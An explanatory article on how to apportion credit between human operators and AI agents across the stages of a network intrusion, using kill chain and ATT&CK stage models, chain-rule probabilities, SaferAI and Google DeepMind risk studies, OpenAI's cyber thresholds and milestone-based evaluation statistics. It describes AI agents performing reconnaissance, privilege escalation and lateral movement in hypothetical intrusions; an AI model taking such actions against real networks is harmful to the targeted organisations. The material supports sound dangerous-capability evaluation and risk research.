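# Dividing credit between human operators and AI agents across the stages of a cyber intrusion

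## Intrusion stages and the question of credit

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network and whatever the intruder then does inside it. Analysts usually divide an intrusion into stages, each of which ends in a checkable state, such as a first foothold in the network. Until recently, human operators carried out every stage themselves with the help of software tools. They can now leave some stages to an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to take many actions in a row without a human choosing each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews research showing AI systems supporting attackers at several steps of an attack. When an operator and an agent succeed at an intrusion together, how much of the success belongs to each depends on how one models the intrusion and what one means by credit.

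### A four-stage intrusion

Suppose an operator wants the design drawings of a company that makes industrial pumps. She starts from outside, knowing little more than the company's name. She finds out who works there and which of its systems face the internet, then chooses a way in. She gets control of one employee's computer, but her account there can open little beyond that employee's files, so she obtains administrator rights. The drawings are on a server elsewhere in the company, and she works her way from the first computer to that server.

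These four stages have standard names. The definitions here follow MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. Reconnaissance is gathering information to help plan the operation. Initial access is getting into the network. Privilege escalation is gaining higher-level permissions than the intruder had on arrival. Lateral movement is moving from one system to others in the same environment. Copying the drawings out would be a further stage, but the story ends at the server to keep the arithmetic short.

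### Two models of the stages

The picture of an intrusion as a chain has a military origin. US targeting doctrine describes an attack on an enemy as a process of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and calls it a "kill chain" because one deficiency anywhere interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried the idea over to computer networks. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and their model has seven phases in a fixed order:

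1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of targets;
2. weaponization, the building of a malicious file;
3. delivery of that file to the target;
4. exploitation, when the intruder's code first runs;
5. installation of a lasting back door;
6. command and control, a channel through which the intruder can give orders;
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing data.

They wrote for defenders, and for each phase they listed defensive actions of six kinds: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Their main argument was that an intruder has to get through all seven phases, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. A brand-new exploit doesn't help an intruder who, in some other phase, reuses a tool that the defenders already recognise. Because the phases happen in order, an analyst who catches an intruder at a late phase can also assume that the earlier ones succeeded,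 and can work backwards to find out how.

The model was built to stop intruders early, so it gives little detail about what they do once inside. In the pump company story, lateral movement falls under the seventh phase, and privilege escalation has no phase of its own. Half of the story therefore falls in the last phase, which makes it hard to use the phases to separate who did what. Hutchins and colleagues also assumed that a person was present at that point, because the malware they had studied needed manual interaction and the command channel gave its owners "hands on the keyboard".

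MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, divides intrusions more finely. MITRE started it in 2013 to document how advanced intruders behaved on Windows networks, for a research project on detecting them after they had got in. It separates tactics, the goals an intruder has at a given moment, from techniques, the ways of reaching them. All four stages of the pump company story are tactics. For years ATT&CK had 14 tactics for company networks, and much of the literature still gives that number. The April 2026 release raised it to 15 by splitting "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). That release had 222 techniques under the 15 tactics.

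ATT&CK is not a chain, however. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no order, and a single intrusion may not include all of them because an intruder's goals change during the operation. An intruder may also repeat a tactic, for example by escalating privileges on one machine and then again on the next. To build a chain from ATT&CK, an analyst has to select and order tactics for a particular kind of attack, and different analysts can do this differently. The next section gives the rules for drawing stages.

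### The chain rule

Once the stages are in order, the probability of getting through all of them is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of passing the first stage. The later factors, p₂ onward, are conditional success probabilities, each the chance of passing a stage given that the attacker passed all earlier ones. The product of all the factors is the probability of end-to-end success in one attempt.

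Here is the calculation for the operator working alone, with invented numbers. The last column follows 1,000 attempts of the same kind.

| Stage | Conditional success probability | Attempts that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.9 | 900 |
| Initial access | 0.3 | 270 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.5 | 135 |
| Lateral movement | 0.4 | 54 |

The product is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.054, so about one attempt in nineteen reaches the server. The 0.4 for lateral movement is a share of the 135 attempts in which the operator had already gained administrator rights. Because it covers only networks where she had already got that far, it is neither her chance of reaching the server when she sets out nor her success rate on an average network.

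The probabilities of the stages can be multiplied even when the stages depend on each other, because by the definition of conditional probability, each stage's factor is its chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. The calculation does assume that every stage is necessary and that each ends in either success or failure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, make both assumptions in nine models of cyber risk that they built at the research group SaferAI, and they describe the result as a first-order approximation. Real intruders can partly succeed at a stage, for example by mapping part of a network or stealing some of the files. They also take steps that improve their odds but aren't required, which a chain of necessary stages cannot represent.

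Uplift is the difference between an attacker's success with AI help and the same attacker's success without it. If an agent raised the operator's initial access from 0.3 to 0.6 and left the other three factors in the chain unchanged, end-to-end success would double from 0.054 to 0.108, an uplift of 5.4 percentage points. Holding the other factors fixed is a strong assumption, and much of the difficulty in later sections arises because it fails.

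Murray and colleagues use "uplift" more broadly. Their "efficacy uplift" is an increase in the probability that an attack succeeds, which is the quantity in this example. They also count "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims.

### Three meanings of credit

Asking who deserves credit for an intrusion can mean asking who did the work, whose absence would have changed the outcome, or what would happen on a new target. The answers can differ for the same intrusion.

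In another version of the pump company example, a human operator and an AI agent work as a team. The agent does the reconnaissance. The operator gets the team in with an employee's password she already happened to have. The agent then gains administrator rights and reaches the server. If credit is judged by work, most of it goes to the agent, which did three of the four stages and issued nearly all the commands.

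But suppose the company's internal network was poorly maintained, and the operator, who has years of practice, would have reached the server by herself a day or two later. Suppose also that the agent had no way in without the password. The intrusion would then have succeeded without the agent but failed at the second stage without the operator. If credit goes to whoever's absence would have changed the outcome, the operator gets all of it.

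Now the team turns to another company, where the password that decided the first intrusion does not work and nobody has another. The operator alone has the probabilities in the table again and succeeds with probability 0.054. If the agent would pass privilege escalation and lateral movement with probability 0.8 each, the team succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.173. The agent alone would pass initial access with probability only 0.05, and it succeeds with probability 0.029. Each partner does far worse alone than the two do together.

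The two questions also need different kinds of evidence. A complete log is enough, or nearly enough, to establish who did the work, but no log can show whose absence would have changed the outcome, because that depends on a run that never took place. Statisticians call this the problem of "causes of effects". *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) contrasts it with the more familiar problem of "effects of causes", which is what an action would probably bring about. The distinction goes back at least to John Stuart Mill in 1843.

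*The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the gap with an example. In a trial, 30% of people who took aspirin recovered from a headache, against 12% of those who did not. These two numbers are all Ann needs to decide whether to take aspirin for a headache, but they are not enough to determine whether the aspirin she took yesterday caused her recovery. Of every 100 people like her who take aspirin, 30 recover. At most 12 of those 30 would have recovered anyway, so the aspirin made the difference for at least 18 of them, or 60%. It could have made the difference for all 30 if aspirin prevents recovery in the people who would have recovered without it. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%, and a bigger trial would not narrow the range.

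The same reasoning applies to the team. Out of 1,000 attempts on companies like the new one, the team succeeds in about 173 and the operator alone in 54. The agent therefore made the difference in at least 119 of the 173 successes, or 69%. An investigator who had only these rates could put the probability that the agent was needed for a particular success at 69% or more. But that success might still have been on a badly kept network like the pump company's, where the agent was not needed at all. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* explains that observing other variables in the case can narrow such a range. Here the obvious variable to observe is the state of the internal network.

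A question about the future can be about a single target rather than targets in general, such as what the team would do to one named company next week. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that people tend to confuse two distinctions here: whether a claim is about the future or the past, and whether it is general or about a single case.

Legal responsibility is a separate question, because a success probability does not determine how the law should treat the people involved. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) works through cases ranging from a civilian who carries out a cyber operation with AI assistance to one whose involvement ends with configuring an autonomous system.

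### Why evaluators ask

Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities at companies, government institutes and independent groups, care mostly about intrusions that have not happened yet, and it matters a great deal to them which stage an agent is good at. An agent that never fails at reconnaissance would raise the end-to-end success rate of the operator in the table from 5.4% to 6%, while one that never fails at initial access would raise it to 18%.

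Who the attacker is matters just as much. Suppose an operator gets into networks nine times in ten but succeeds at lateral movement only one time in ten. With the other two figures as before, her overall probability of success is 0.0405. An agent that never fails at initial access raises it only to 0.045, while a mediocre agent that brings her lateral movement up to 0.4 raises it to 0.162. A judgement of risk therefore depends on whether the agent supplies the stage that attackers lack or one they could already do.

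Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They chose seven common types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then used incident data and expert interviews to look for the bottlenecks in each type, the stages that hold attackers up most, and picked 50 test challenges to match. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, or 22%. It solved 40% of the challenges that required avoiding detection and 6.25% of those that required exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are far out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the gap between them is instructive because the overall score doesn't show it.

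They counted a stage as a bottleneck based on the time, effort and knowledge it requires, as well as how often attackers fail at it. This is sensible because an agent that takes over a stage attackers could already complete may let them do it faster and against more targets. The chain rule does not account for these gains. Murray and colleagues modelled the probability of success alongside the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the harm from each success. All four contributed to the rise in risk in their models. They also found more uplift at initial access and two other tactics than at the remaining eleven. These findings rest on judgement rather than measurement. Human experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine risk models, and language models playing experts supplied them for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the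 exact numbers.

AI companies have written similar distinctions into their safety rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which compares what attackers can do with and without the model. The "Critical" level depends instead on who does the work. A model reaches it if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or if it devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI applied that definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reporting on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported later that month, in *OpenAI is rewriting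 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way. Under the current wording, a run in which the operator supplied the password would not demonstrate the Critical level, however many of the other stages the agent carried out. The same run could still be evidence for the High level if those stages had been holding attackers back.

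## Deciding what counts as a stage

The pump company example started with four defined stages. An analyst who starts from a real intrusion, or from a catalogue such as ATT&CK, has to decide where each stage ends. That choice affects both the calculated chance of success and how much credit the operator and the agent each receive.

### Conditions for multiplying

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the probability of end-to-end success when every stage is necessary, has an end state that an observer can check, and can be reached only through the earlier stages. A stage is necessary if failing it ends the attempt.

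Necessity often fails in practice. In the table for the operator working alone, she gains a foothold in 270 of 1,000 attempts, gets administrator rights in 135 of those and reaches the server in 54. Suppose that in 27 of the other 135 attempts, she reaches the server without administrator rights because it is open to every employee. She now succeeds in 81 attempts, but the four stage probabilities still multiply to 0.054. The analyst can fix this by merging privilege escalation and lateral movement into a single stage that runs from the first computer to the server. The operator passes this stage in 81 of 270 attempts, or 0.3, and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 gives the correct 0.081. But the merged chain no longer shows who obtained the administrator rights, so an agent that did only that step has to share credit for the stage with the operator.

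A vague end state makes it unclear which stage should get credit, but it doesn't change the product of the stages' success rates. One observer might count reconnaissance as complete once the operator has a list of staff and internet-facing systems, which gives the table's 0.9 for reconnaissance and 0.3 for initial access. A stricter observer might wait until the operator has found a weakness worth trying, which happens in 540 of the 1,000 attempts and gives 0.54 for reconnaissance and 0.5 for initial access. Both get 0.27 for the two stages together. But an agent that is good at finding weaknesses improves initial access under the first definition and reconnaissance under the stricter one, so evaluators have to settle the definition before they measure anything.

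The chain rule lets an analyst multiply probabilities for any list of events, whatever order they happen in, as long as each probability is conditional on every event earlier in the list. The conditions are shorter when the events must happen in a fixed order. If an intruder can get administrator rights only after gaining a foothold, anyone with those rights must have had a foothold, so a condition that includes the rights doesn't need to include the foothold.

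### Tactics that repeat or change places

When an intruder repeats a tactic, later uses can have different odds of success from the first. Suppose the operator needs three hops between computers to reach the server. The first succeeds half the time. She can then reuse the method that worked, so the second and third succeed with probability 0.9 each. Lateral movement as a whole then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. An analyst who applied the first hop's 0.5 to all three would get 0.125.

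Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, who build their models from ATT&CK tactics, deal with repetition by asking experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic in the attack. They point out that later uses may well be easier for the reason just given. They concede that the question is hard to answer, because an expert has to imagine how often the tactic will come up and how each success affects the next attempt. A single number also makes it awkward to divide credit. If the operator works out the first hop and the agent repeats it twice, the agent has done two thirds of the hops even though the operator did the only difficult one.

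Changing the order of the tactics causes a different error. Some intruders move to a second computer first and gain administrator rights there. They use the same two tactics as the operator in the table, but the table's 0.4 applies only to someone who already has the rights. Both 0.5 and 0.4 describe a different route, so their product does not apply to these intruders.

Analysts can avoid both problems by defining stages as states of the network, such as "controls the employee's computer" and "controls the file server". They then count each state once, when the intruder first reaches it, however many tactics that took. But a list of states fits only one kind of network, so results from different networks become harder to compare.

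### The SaferAI models

Murray and colleagues worked with tactics because they wanted estimates for whole classes of target. They rejected attack trees, which map the routes through a particular network, because one network cannot represent a whole class, data about specific network set-ups is sparse, and a full tree might need more expert estimates than anyone could collect. Each of their nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The attackers range from OC1 (an amateur) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states) on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

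| Attack | Attacker | Typical target |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data |
| Phishing for passwords to sell | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms |
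| Ransomware | OC3 | Large firms |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Mid-sized electricity utility |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Major electricity utility |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor |

For each scenario, they asked whether failure at each of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had could make the whole attack fail. They left out any tactic for which they saw no clear way this could happen. The invoice fraud scenario, for example, has no lateral movement. They sometimes left out Defense Evasion as well, because an attacker's skill at hiding already affects the chance of passing the other tactics and would otherwise count twice. Each remaining tactic is an event the attacker either passes or fails.

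Some tactics they divided further into techniques. They did this when AI might help with one technique more than another, and only for techniques essential to the scenario. They kept a tactic whole when nobody could say how the attacker would go about it, as with initial access by a state, or when attackers nearly always succeed at it anyway. Three rules then combine the techniques:

- AND, when the attacker needs every technique to work.
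- OR, when one success is enough and the attacker can try them all.
- CHOICE, when one success is enough but the attacker can try only one.

Suppose the pump company operator has two ways in. Deceiving an employee works with probability 0.2, and using a flaw in an exposed system works with probability 0.125. If she can try both and they are independent, she gets in with probability 0.2 + 0.125 − 0.2 × 0.125, which is the 0.3 in the table. If a failed first try would alert the company, she has to choose one, and her chance is 0.2 at best. If she needed both to work, her chance would be 0.025.

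If an agent raises the chance of using the flaw from 0.125 to 0.5, the chance of initial access rises from 0.3 to 0.6 under OR. Under CHOICE, it stays at 0.2 if she goes on deceiving employees out of habit and rises to 0.5 if she switches to the flaw. OR also allows successes for which no single technique was necessary. Both techniques would have worked in one attempt in ten (0.2 × 0.5), and in those attempts the agent's technique made no difference to the result.

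Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper from SaferAI, set out how to combine whole routes in the same way, but warn that routes with stages in common need care. Both ways into the pump company lead to the same privilege escalation and lateral movement. An analyst who computed each complete route separately and then applied OR would get 0.058 instead of 0.054, because the calculation would give the operator two independent tries at stages she faces only once. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their models don't contain every path to success. Such models normally include a "leak" term to allow for routes nobody has thought of, but they set it to zero, so a route outside the model is given no probability.

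### Conditioning on the previous tactic

The full chain rule asks a great deal of an expert. To estimate the eighth tactic, she has to suppose that all seven earlier ones have succeeded. Murray and colleagues ask for less. They condition each tactic only on the one before it, which gives

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

where sᵢ means passing tactic number i. In their models every factor also depends on how capable the AI is. They argue that this is equivalent to the full chain rule, as far as overall success is concerned, because each tactic is necessary.

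That argument isn't sufficient. Suppose an operator already has a foothold and still needs a lasting back door, administrator rights and access to the server. She needs the back door to keep copying new drawings for months, but she can get administrator rights without it. The numbers below, again invented, are for 1,000 attempts.

| | Attempts | Gain administrator rights | Also reach the server |
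|---|---|---|---|
| With a back door | 500 | 300 | 240 |
| Without a back door | 500 | 200 | 40 |

Only the 240 attempts in the last column of the first row achieve all three, so the true probability of success is 0.24. The full chain rule gives the same answer, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, where 0.8 is the share of the 300 attempts with both a back door and administrator rights that go on to reach the server. The shortened formula replaces 0.8 with the share of all attempts with administrator rights that reach the server, whether or not they have a back door. That share is 280 out of 500, or 0.56, which makes the product 0.168. This is 30% too low, even though all three tactics are necessary here.

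The shortened formula is correct if passing one stage implies having passed all the earlier ones. If nobody could get administrator rights without a back door, the 200 attempts in the second row would not exist, the last factor would be 240 out of 300, and the two formulas would agree. They would also agree if the back door made no difference to the chance of reaching the server once the operator had administrator rights. A chain of states usually meets the first condition, but a list of ATT&CK tactics may not, and Murray and colleagues say that their list doesn't have to follow the order of the attack.

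It is hard to tell how much this affects their results. An expert who hears "given that privilege escalation succeeded" probably pictures an attack that has gone to plan so far. If so, her estimate is already conditional on success at all the earlier stages, and multiplying the estimates gives the right overall probability. Murray and colleagues also note that making every factor depend on the AI's capability accounts for some of the correlation between tactics, although other shared causes remain. They accept that their model can't answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one tactic is to succeed given that another has.

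### Help with reconnaissance

In some of the nine models, reconnaissance and Resource Development, the tactic in which attackers prepare malware, accounts and other resources, each have a success probability of 100%. The reasoning is that an attacker who fails at either never launches the attack, so the failure should reduce the number of attempts rather than the chance that an attempt succeeds.

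Fixing campaign-level tactics such as reconnaissance at 100% is convenient because the remaining chain describes a single target. In the scenario of the criminal who phishes for passwords to sell, he researches an industry once and then emails hundreds or thousands of people in it. Reconnaissance happens once per campaign, while getting in happens once per target. If a chain mixed the two, "attempt" would have no consistent meaning.

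But finished reconnaissance can still be good or bad. Better research leads to a more convincing email, and more people click on it. Murray and colleagues give reconnaissance a success probability of 100%, which cannot rise, so they count this improvement under the tactics that benefit from it. They acknowledge this, and the overall success probability can still be right. However, it moves credit for the AI's contribution to a stage where the AI may have done nothing.

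In the pump company example, counting only attempts in which reconnaissance is complete, the operator working alone succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.06. If the agent does only the reconnaissance, it finds a better way in than she would have, which raises her chance of initial access from 0.3 to 0.45 and end-to-end success to 0.09. The stage ratio, which is a stage's probability with the agent divided by its probability without, is 1 for reconnaissance and 1.5 for initial access. The gain comes from the quality of the agent's reconnaissance, and if the operator took over that stage again and everything else stayed the same, success would fall back to 0.06. But because reconnaissance is scored only as pass or fail, its quality affects only the ratio for initial access. Someone reading the ratios would therefore conclude that the agent is good at getting into networks, even though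 the operator did that stage herself.

A rule for limiting the number of estimates has a similar effect elsewhere in the models. Murray and colleagues did not ask how AI changes any probability that was already at least 85% without it. This omission matters little for a single tactic, because a probability of 0.85 can rise by a factor of at most 1.18. But the combined probability for three such tactics could rise by a factor of up to 1.63, and the models would show no AI help at any of them.

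### Estimates and results

Murray and colleagues had human experts estimate only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, each expert estimated ten quantities describing what an attacker could do with an AI that could solve that task and every easier one, making 50 estimates per round. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

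Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate experts with five different professional backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. They agreed much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. This is some reassurance about the stage probabilities, but it comes from only one of the nine scenarios, and the nine human experts could themselves be wrong.

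A little evidence also suggests that a reviewer can catch bad numbers. Murray and colleagues report in the methodology paper that they gave one expert reviewer twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. However, the experiment involved only one person, and he judged estimates for attacks without AI, which have at least some historical data behind them.

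With the best AI of October 2025, expected yearly losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, all except espionage and ransomware against large firms. The probability that an attack succeeds also rose in seven, all except espionage and data theft with bought passwords. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for the falls in risk. The first is that the simulated experts often wrote that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The second is unrelated to what AI can do. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the earlier estimates without AI, and when those earlier ranges had a long upper tail, cutting it off lowered the average.

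The paper uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, to compare how much each tactic contributed. In this version, each tactic's share depends on the logarithm of its stage ratio, so a tactic fixed at 100% both with and without AI gets a share of zero. The summary lists Execution (running the attacker's code), Impact (damaging or disrupting the target) and Initial Access as the tactics with the most uplift. The detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation, and describe no consistent pattern across the scenarios. Initial Access is among the largest contributors in many scenarios but has a negative share in others.

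The ranking therefore partly reflects how the chain was drawn. Some of the uplift at Execution and Initial Access may belong to research and preparation, to which the models could not assign it. The estimates also describe AI models that are now a year old. Murray and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers but think the results may still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. That seems reasonable for comparing whole scenarios, but the comparison between tactics is weaker because the chain's rules treat tactics differently.

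### Costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from what each stage costs the attacker. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make expensive stages cheap, and they compare tracking this to measuring inflation. Evaluators would follow the cost of a basket of typical attacks, stage by stage, as economists follow the price of a basket of goods.

Rodriguez and colleagues list seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic between two parties, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks through previously unknown flaws. Murray and colleagues started from this list but objected that its categories do not cover the full course of an attack. Phishing, for example, is one step of an intrusion. This objection applies more to the labels than to the method, since Rodriguez and colleagues go on to examine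 each type across the seven phases of the kill chain.

To find out which phases are expensive, Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen attacks from 2010 onward that had done, or could have done, exceptional damage. For each phase, the experts estimated the working days and money that a colleague of average skill would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. On average, weaponization took about 36% of the resources, reconnaissance about 19%, and installation of a back door about 3%.

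These shares are rough because the experts all came from one company, a single attack accounts for a third of the average for the last phase, actions on objectives, and attacks of this size are unusual. Still, the shares contrast sharply with the SaferAI models. Reconnaissance and building malicious files are the two most expensive phases in the survey, and they correspond to the two tactics whose success probability SaferAI sometimes fixes at 100%. The two results are compatible, because an attacker can be almost certain to finish a stage and still spend months on it. If an agent took over such a stage, it would get a lot of credit under a method based on costs but no direct credit under one that multiplies success probabilities.

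A probability model can still reflect the saving, but outside the chain of stages. If weaponization takes 36% of an attacker's resources and an agent does it without using any, the same resources cover about 56% more attacks. This would appear in the SaferAI models as more attempts per attacker. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues call the probability and cost approaches complementary. They prefer probability because it has a clear definition in every field of risk, whereas cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into a common unit, but they say cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

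### How finely to divide

An analyst who has met all the conditions for multiplying must still choose how many stages to divide the intrusion into. Suppose the operator does the first three stages at the pump company and the agent does lateral movement, with the probabilities in the table unchanged. The agent has done one stage of four, or 25%. Suppose the analyst then divides lateral movement into three stages: locating the server, obtaining an account that works on it, and logging in. If their conditional success probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.625, they multiply to 0.4, so end-to-end success is still 0.054. But the agent has now done three stages of six, or 50%. If the analyst had divided reconnaissance into three instead, the agent's share would have been one in six.

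A count of "stages done by the agent" therefore depends as much on how the analyst drew the diagram as on what the agent did. Stage ratios are more robust. If the agent doubles the chance of lateral movement from 0.4 to 0.8, the ratios of the three smaller stages must multiply to 2, however the analyst drew them. The finer chain can also show where the improvement comes from. The agent might raise the first probability from 0.8 to 1 and the third from 0.625 to 1 but leave the second unchanged, which would mean it is no better than the operator at obtaining a working account.

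The 10% rule for bottlenecks has the same weakness as the count. A phase that takes 24% of an attacker's resources is a bottleneck. Splitting it into three equal parts of 8% leaves no bottleneck, although the attacker has the same work to do. The bottleneck labels in the Google DeepMind survey therefore apply only to the kill chain's seven phases. A survey using ATT&CK's longer list of tactics could find fewer bottlenecks in the same attacks.

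Dividing an intrusion into more stages can make the estimates better or worse. The methodology paper lists three benefits: an expert can judge a narrow step more easily, evaluators can match it to a particular test, and the model shows which step holds the attacker back. But an expert asked whether a state could get into a certain kind of network can draw on everything she knows about such cases, including routes that nobody has listed, and dividing the question leaves those routes out. Different experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, so the product of their answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

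Murray and colleagues keep dividing an attack into steps until an expert can estimate each step and the step captures the different ways AI could help. They avoid steps that are merely useful to the attacker, steps whose failure an earlier step already covers, and steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. They also leave a stage whole when there is data on how often attackers pass it but not on how they pass it.

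## Measuring success at each stage

The stage probabilities in the SaferAI models are estimates, but evaluators can measure them for an agent working alone. They can run the agent on a test network, reset the network and repeat as often as resources allow. They can start every run at the beginning of the intrusion and record how far each one gets, or start the agent partway along and test one stage at a time.

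### Full runs

In a full run, the agent starts at the first stage and continues until it fails, runs out of resources or reaches the goal. Evaluators estimate a stage's conditional success probability by dividing the number of runs that passed the stage by the number that reached it.

Suppose they test the agent from the pump company example by itself, 100 times, with no stolen password to help it. Its true probabilities are 0.9 for reconnaissance, 0.05 for initial access and 0.8 for each of the last two stages. The counts might come out like this:

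| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Initial access | 90 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Privilege escalation | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.28–0.99 |
| Lateral movement | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.19–0.99 |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each stage's success probability. Of the 90 runs that reach initial access, 85 fail there, so the evaluators learn very little about the two later stages, where the agent does well. They would need about 2,800 full runs to see 100 attempts at lateral movement.

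Multiplying the four stage estimates gives 90/100 × 5/90 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/100, the share of runs that finished, because the counts in the middle cancel. Dividing full runs into stages therefore shows where the agent stops, but it doesn't make the estimate of end-to-end success more precise. The advantage of that estimate is that it includes every run that reaches the server, whichever way the agent got there.

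### Prepared starts

With a prepared start, evaluators set up the network as it would be if the agent had already passed the earlier stages. To test lateral movement, for instance, they give the agent control of one employee's computer with administrator rights. Every run from that point tests that stage. If 80 of 100 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 0.71 to 0.87. The evaluators do the same for each of the other stages and multiply the success rates.

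Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this approach for AI agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) and called it the milestone method. A milestone is a subtask that marks partial progress, so it corresponds to a stage. Phuong and colleagues set up each starting point using a human-written solution to the earlier milestones. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues describe the method and its central assumption, that an agent can solve the task only by completing every milestone in the given order.

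The formula conditions each milestone only on the one before it, like the shortened formula in the SaferAI models. This simplification is less of a problem here because a prepared state contains the results of all the earlier milestones.

Prepared starts also make the estimate of end-to-end success more precise. Højmark and colleagues compare the variance of the two estimates, which measures how much each would change if evaluators repeated the whole experiment. Let p be the probability of end-to-end success, pᵢ the probability for stage i, and N the number of runs, either of the whole task or from each start. When N is large, the variances are approximately

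full runs: p² × (1/p − 1) / N

prepared starts: p² × [(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] / N

The variance with prepared starts is never higher than with full runs, and the size of the reduction depends on how the difficulty is distributed across the stages. For the agent in the table, the terms 1/pᵢ − 1 add up to 19.6, of which initial access contributes 19. For full runs, 1/p − 1 is 33.7, so prepared starts reduce the variance by 42%. If the same overall difficulty were spread evenly over the four stages, with a success probability of 0.41 at each, the reduction would be 83%. Prepared starts also let evaluators give most of their runs to the hardest stage, which they can't do when every run has to start from the beginning.

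The difference is greatest when the agent never succeeds. After 40 failures in 40 full runs, its chance of end-to-end success could still be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence. Suppose the evaluators divide the 40 runs equally among four prepared starts, and every run fails again. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call this a "clean sheet" and prove an upper limit on the agent's chance of completing the whole chain in a single attempt. Here the limit is 0.072 × 0.072 × 0.072 × 0.072, which is less than 0.003%. If the chance were any higher, the stages would have to be so easy that 40 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

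Forty failures thus support a limit of 7.2% or 0.003%, depending on where the runs started. The lower figure requires much stronger assumptions. The agent must have no way around any of the milestones. It must also never be more likely to pass a stage in a real intrusion than from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this second condition the transport assumption and note that the test does not check it. The limit also rises when an attacker can try many times, as the next section explains.

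### Højmark and colleagues' test

To test the milestone method, Højmark and colleagues applied both ways of counting to the same ten tasks. The tasks were short problems in programming, arithmetic and logic, with two to eight milestones each, and none involved hacking. Several were adapted from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The agents used GPT-4o or, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5, so the success rates themselves are long out of date.

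For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 runs for each milestone. Each run from a later milestone continued a randomly chosen earlier run that had passed the previous milestone, rather than starting from a state prepared with a human solution. It could use only as many messages as the earlier run had left. This made the test favourable to the method, since the agent had produced the starting states itself.

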